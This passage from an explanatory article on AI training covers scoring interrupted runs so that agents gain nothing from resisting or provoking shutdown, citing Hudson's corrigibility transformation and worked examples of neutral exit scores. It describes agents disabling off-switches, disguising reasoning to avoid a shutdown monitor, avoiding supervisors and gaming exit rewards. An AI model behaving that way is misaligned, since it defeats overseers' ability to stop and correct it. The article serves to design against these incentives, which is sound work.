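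The most direct remedy is to keep the decision to stop from affecting the score. Whether a person ends the run for any reason or the model takes an exit, the run gets the score it would have earned by continuing.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) develops a version of this idea for shutdown requests. In a gridworld much like the off-switch test, penalising the agent for refusing requests gives it a reason to press the button that disables them, while rewarding it for accepting them gives it a reason to trigger them on purpose.

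Hudson's solution is to score each action as if the agent could refuse every request to stop without losing anything, then add a small bonus if it chooses to accept requests. Suppose that, without interruptions, the direct route is worth 8 and the detour to the button is worth 6, and that the bonus is 0.1. Going directly and accepting requests scores 8.1, compared with 8 for going directly and refusing, and 6.1 for taking the detour and accepting. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not a request comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

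The idea worked in simple gridworlds. Hudson also tested it on language models using only instructions, and they became much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. Using it in training would require an accurate estimate of the reward each action would earn if the run weren't stopped.

That estimate is the hard part of neutral scoring. As the eight attempts showed, a score of zero isn't neutral for a model that expects to lose points. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which an agent that gets zero at shutdown and negative rewards everywhere else seeks to shut down immediately.

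No other fixed exit score works for long either. If right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, an exit score of −0.6 is neutral when the model has a 20% chance of success. On average, the model would gain 0.36 by leaving a task it has a 2% chance of solving and lose 0.6 by leaving one it has a 50% chance of solving. The neutral score also rises as the model improves, so a developer would have to keep updating the exit score.

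Even an estimate that is right on average can reward leaving if the model has more information about its chances than the estimator does. Suppose half the attempts are hopeless and half have a 20% chance of success, but the estimator gives every attempt a 10% chance, so an exit always scores −0.8. A model that can distinguish the two kinds gains 0.2 by leaving a hopeless attempt and loses 0.2 by leaving one with a 20% chance, so it learns to leave only the hopeless ones. Estimating the chance by continuing the model's own transcript largely avoids this problem, because the continuations use all the information the model had when it stopped.

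Riedl and Harrison raise a similar objection to giving an agent extra reward to make up for an interruption. The right amount is hard to calculate, and the software has to credit it to the right states, or the agent may still learn to disable the button.

Neutral scoring also gives a model no reason to use an exit well. A developer who wants the model to hand back impossible tasks has to teach that separately, without also teaching it to give up on solvable ones. Since the score will never be exactly neutral, the developer also has to decide whether to err high or low. A score that is slightly too high encourages needless exits and protests, while one that is slightly too low can discourage useful reports.

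### Which remedy fits which stop?

The right remedy depends mainly on why the run stopped and whether it is acceptable to let it continue out of sight.

| Reason for the stop | Suggested treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | If the limit is part of the task, show the model how much time is left and score the result. If it only saves money, resume the attempt later or estimate its score. | A poor estimate can reward running out the clock or rushing. |
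| Crash | Restart from the last saved state. Mask the run only if the model didn't cause the crash. | Masking removes more long attempts than short ones. |
| Safety stop | Stop at once. Penalise the dangerous behaviour whether or not anyone stopped it, and give the stop itself a neutral score. | If only stopped runs receive the penalty, the model may learn to avoid the supervisor. |
| Welfare stop | Stop at once. Predict the score from progress on the task, without continuing the conversation. | A prediction that is too high rewards protest, and one that is too low suppresses it. |
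| Test run | Stop whenever there is a good reason. Keep the transcript out of training data and the agent's memory. | The transcript may leak into later training, and a model whose tests end early may look safer than it is. |
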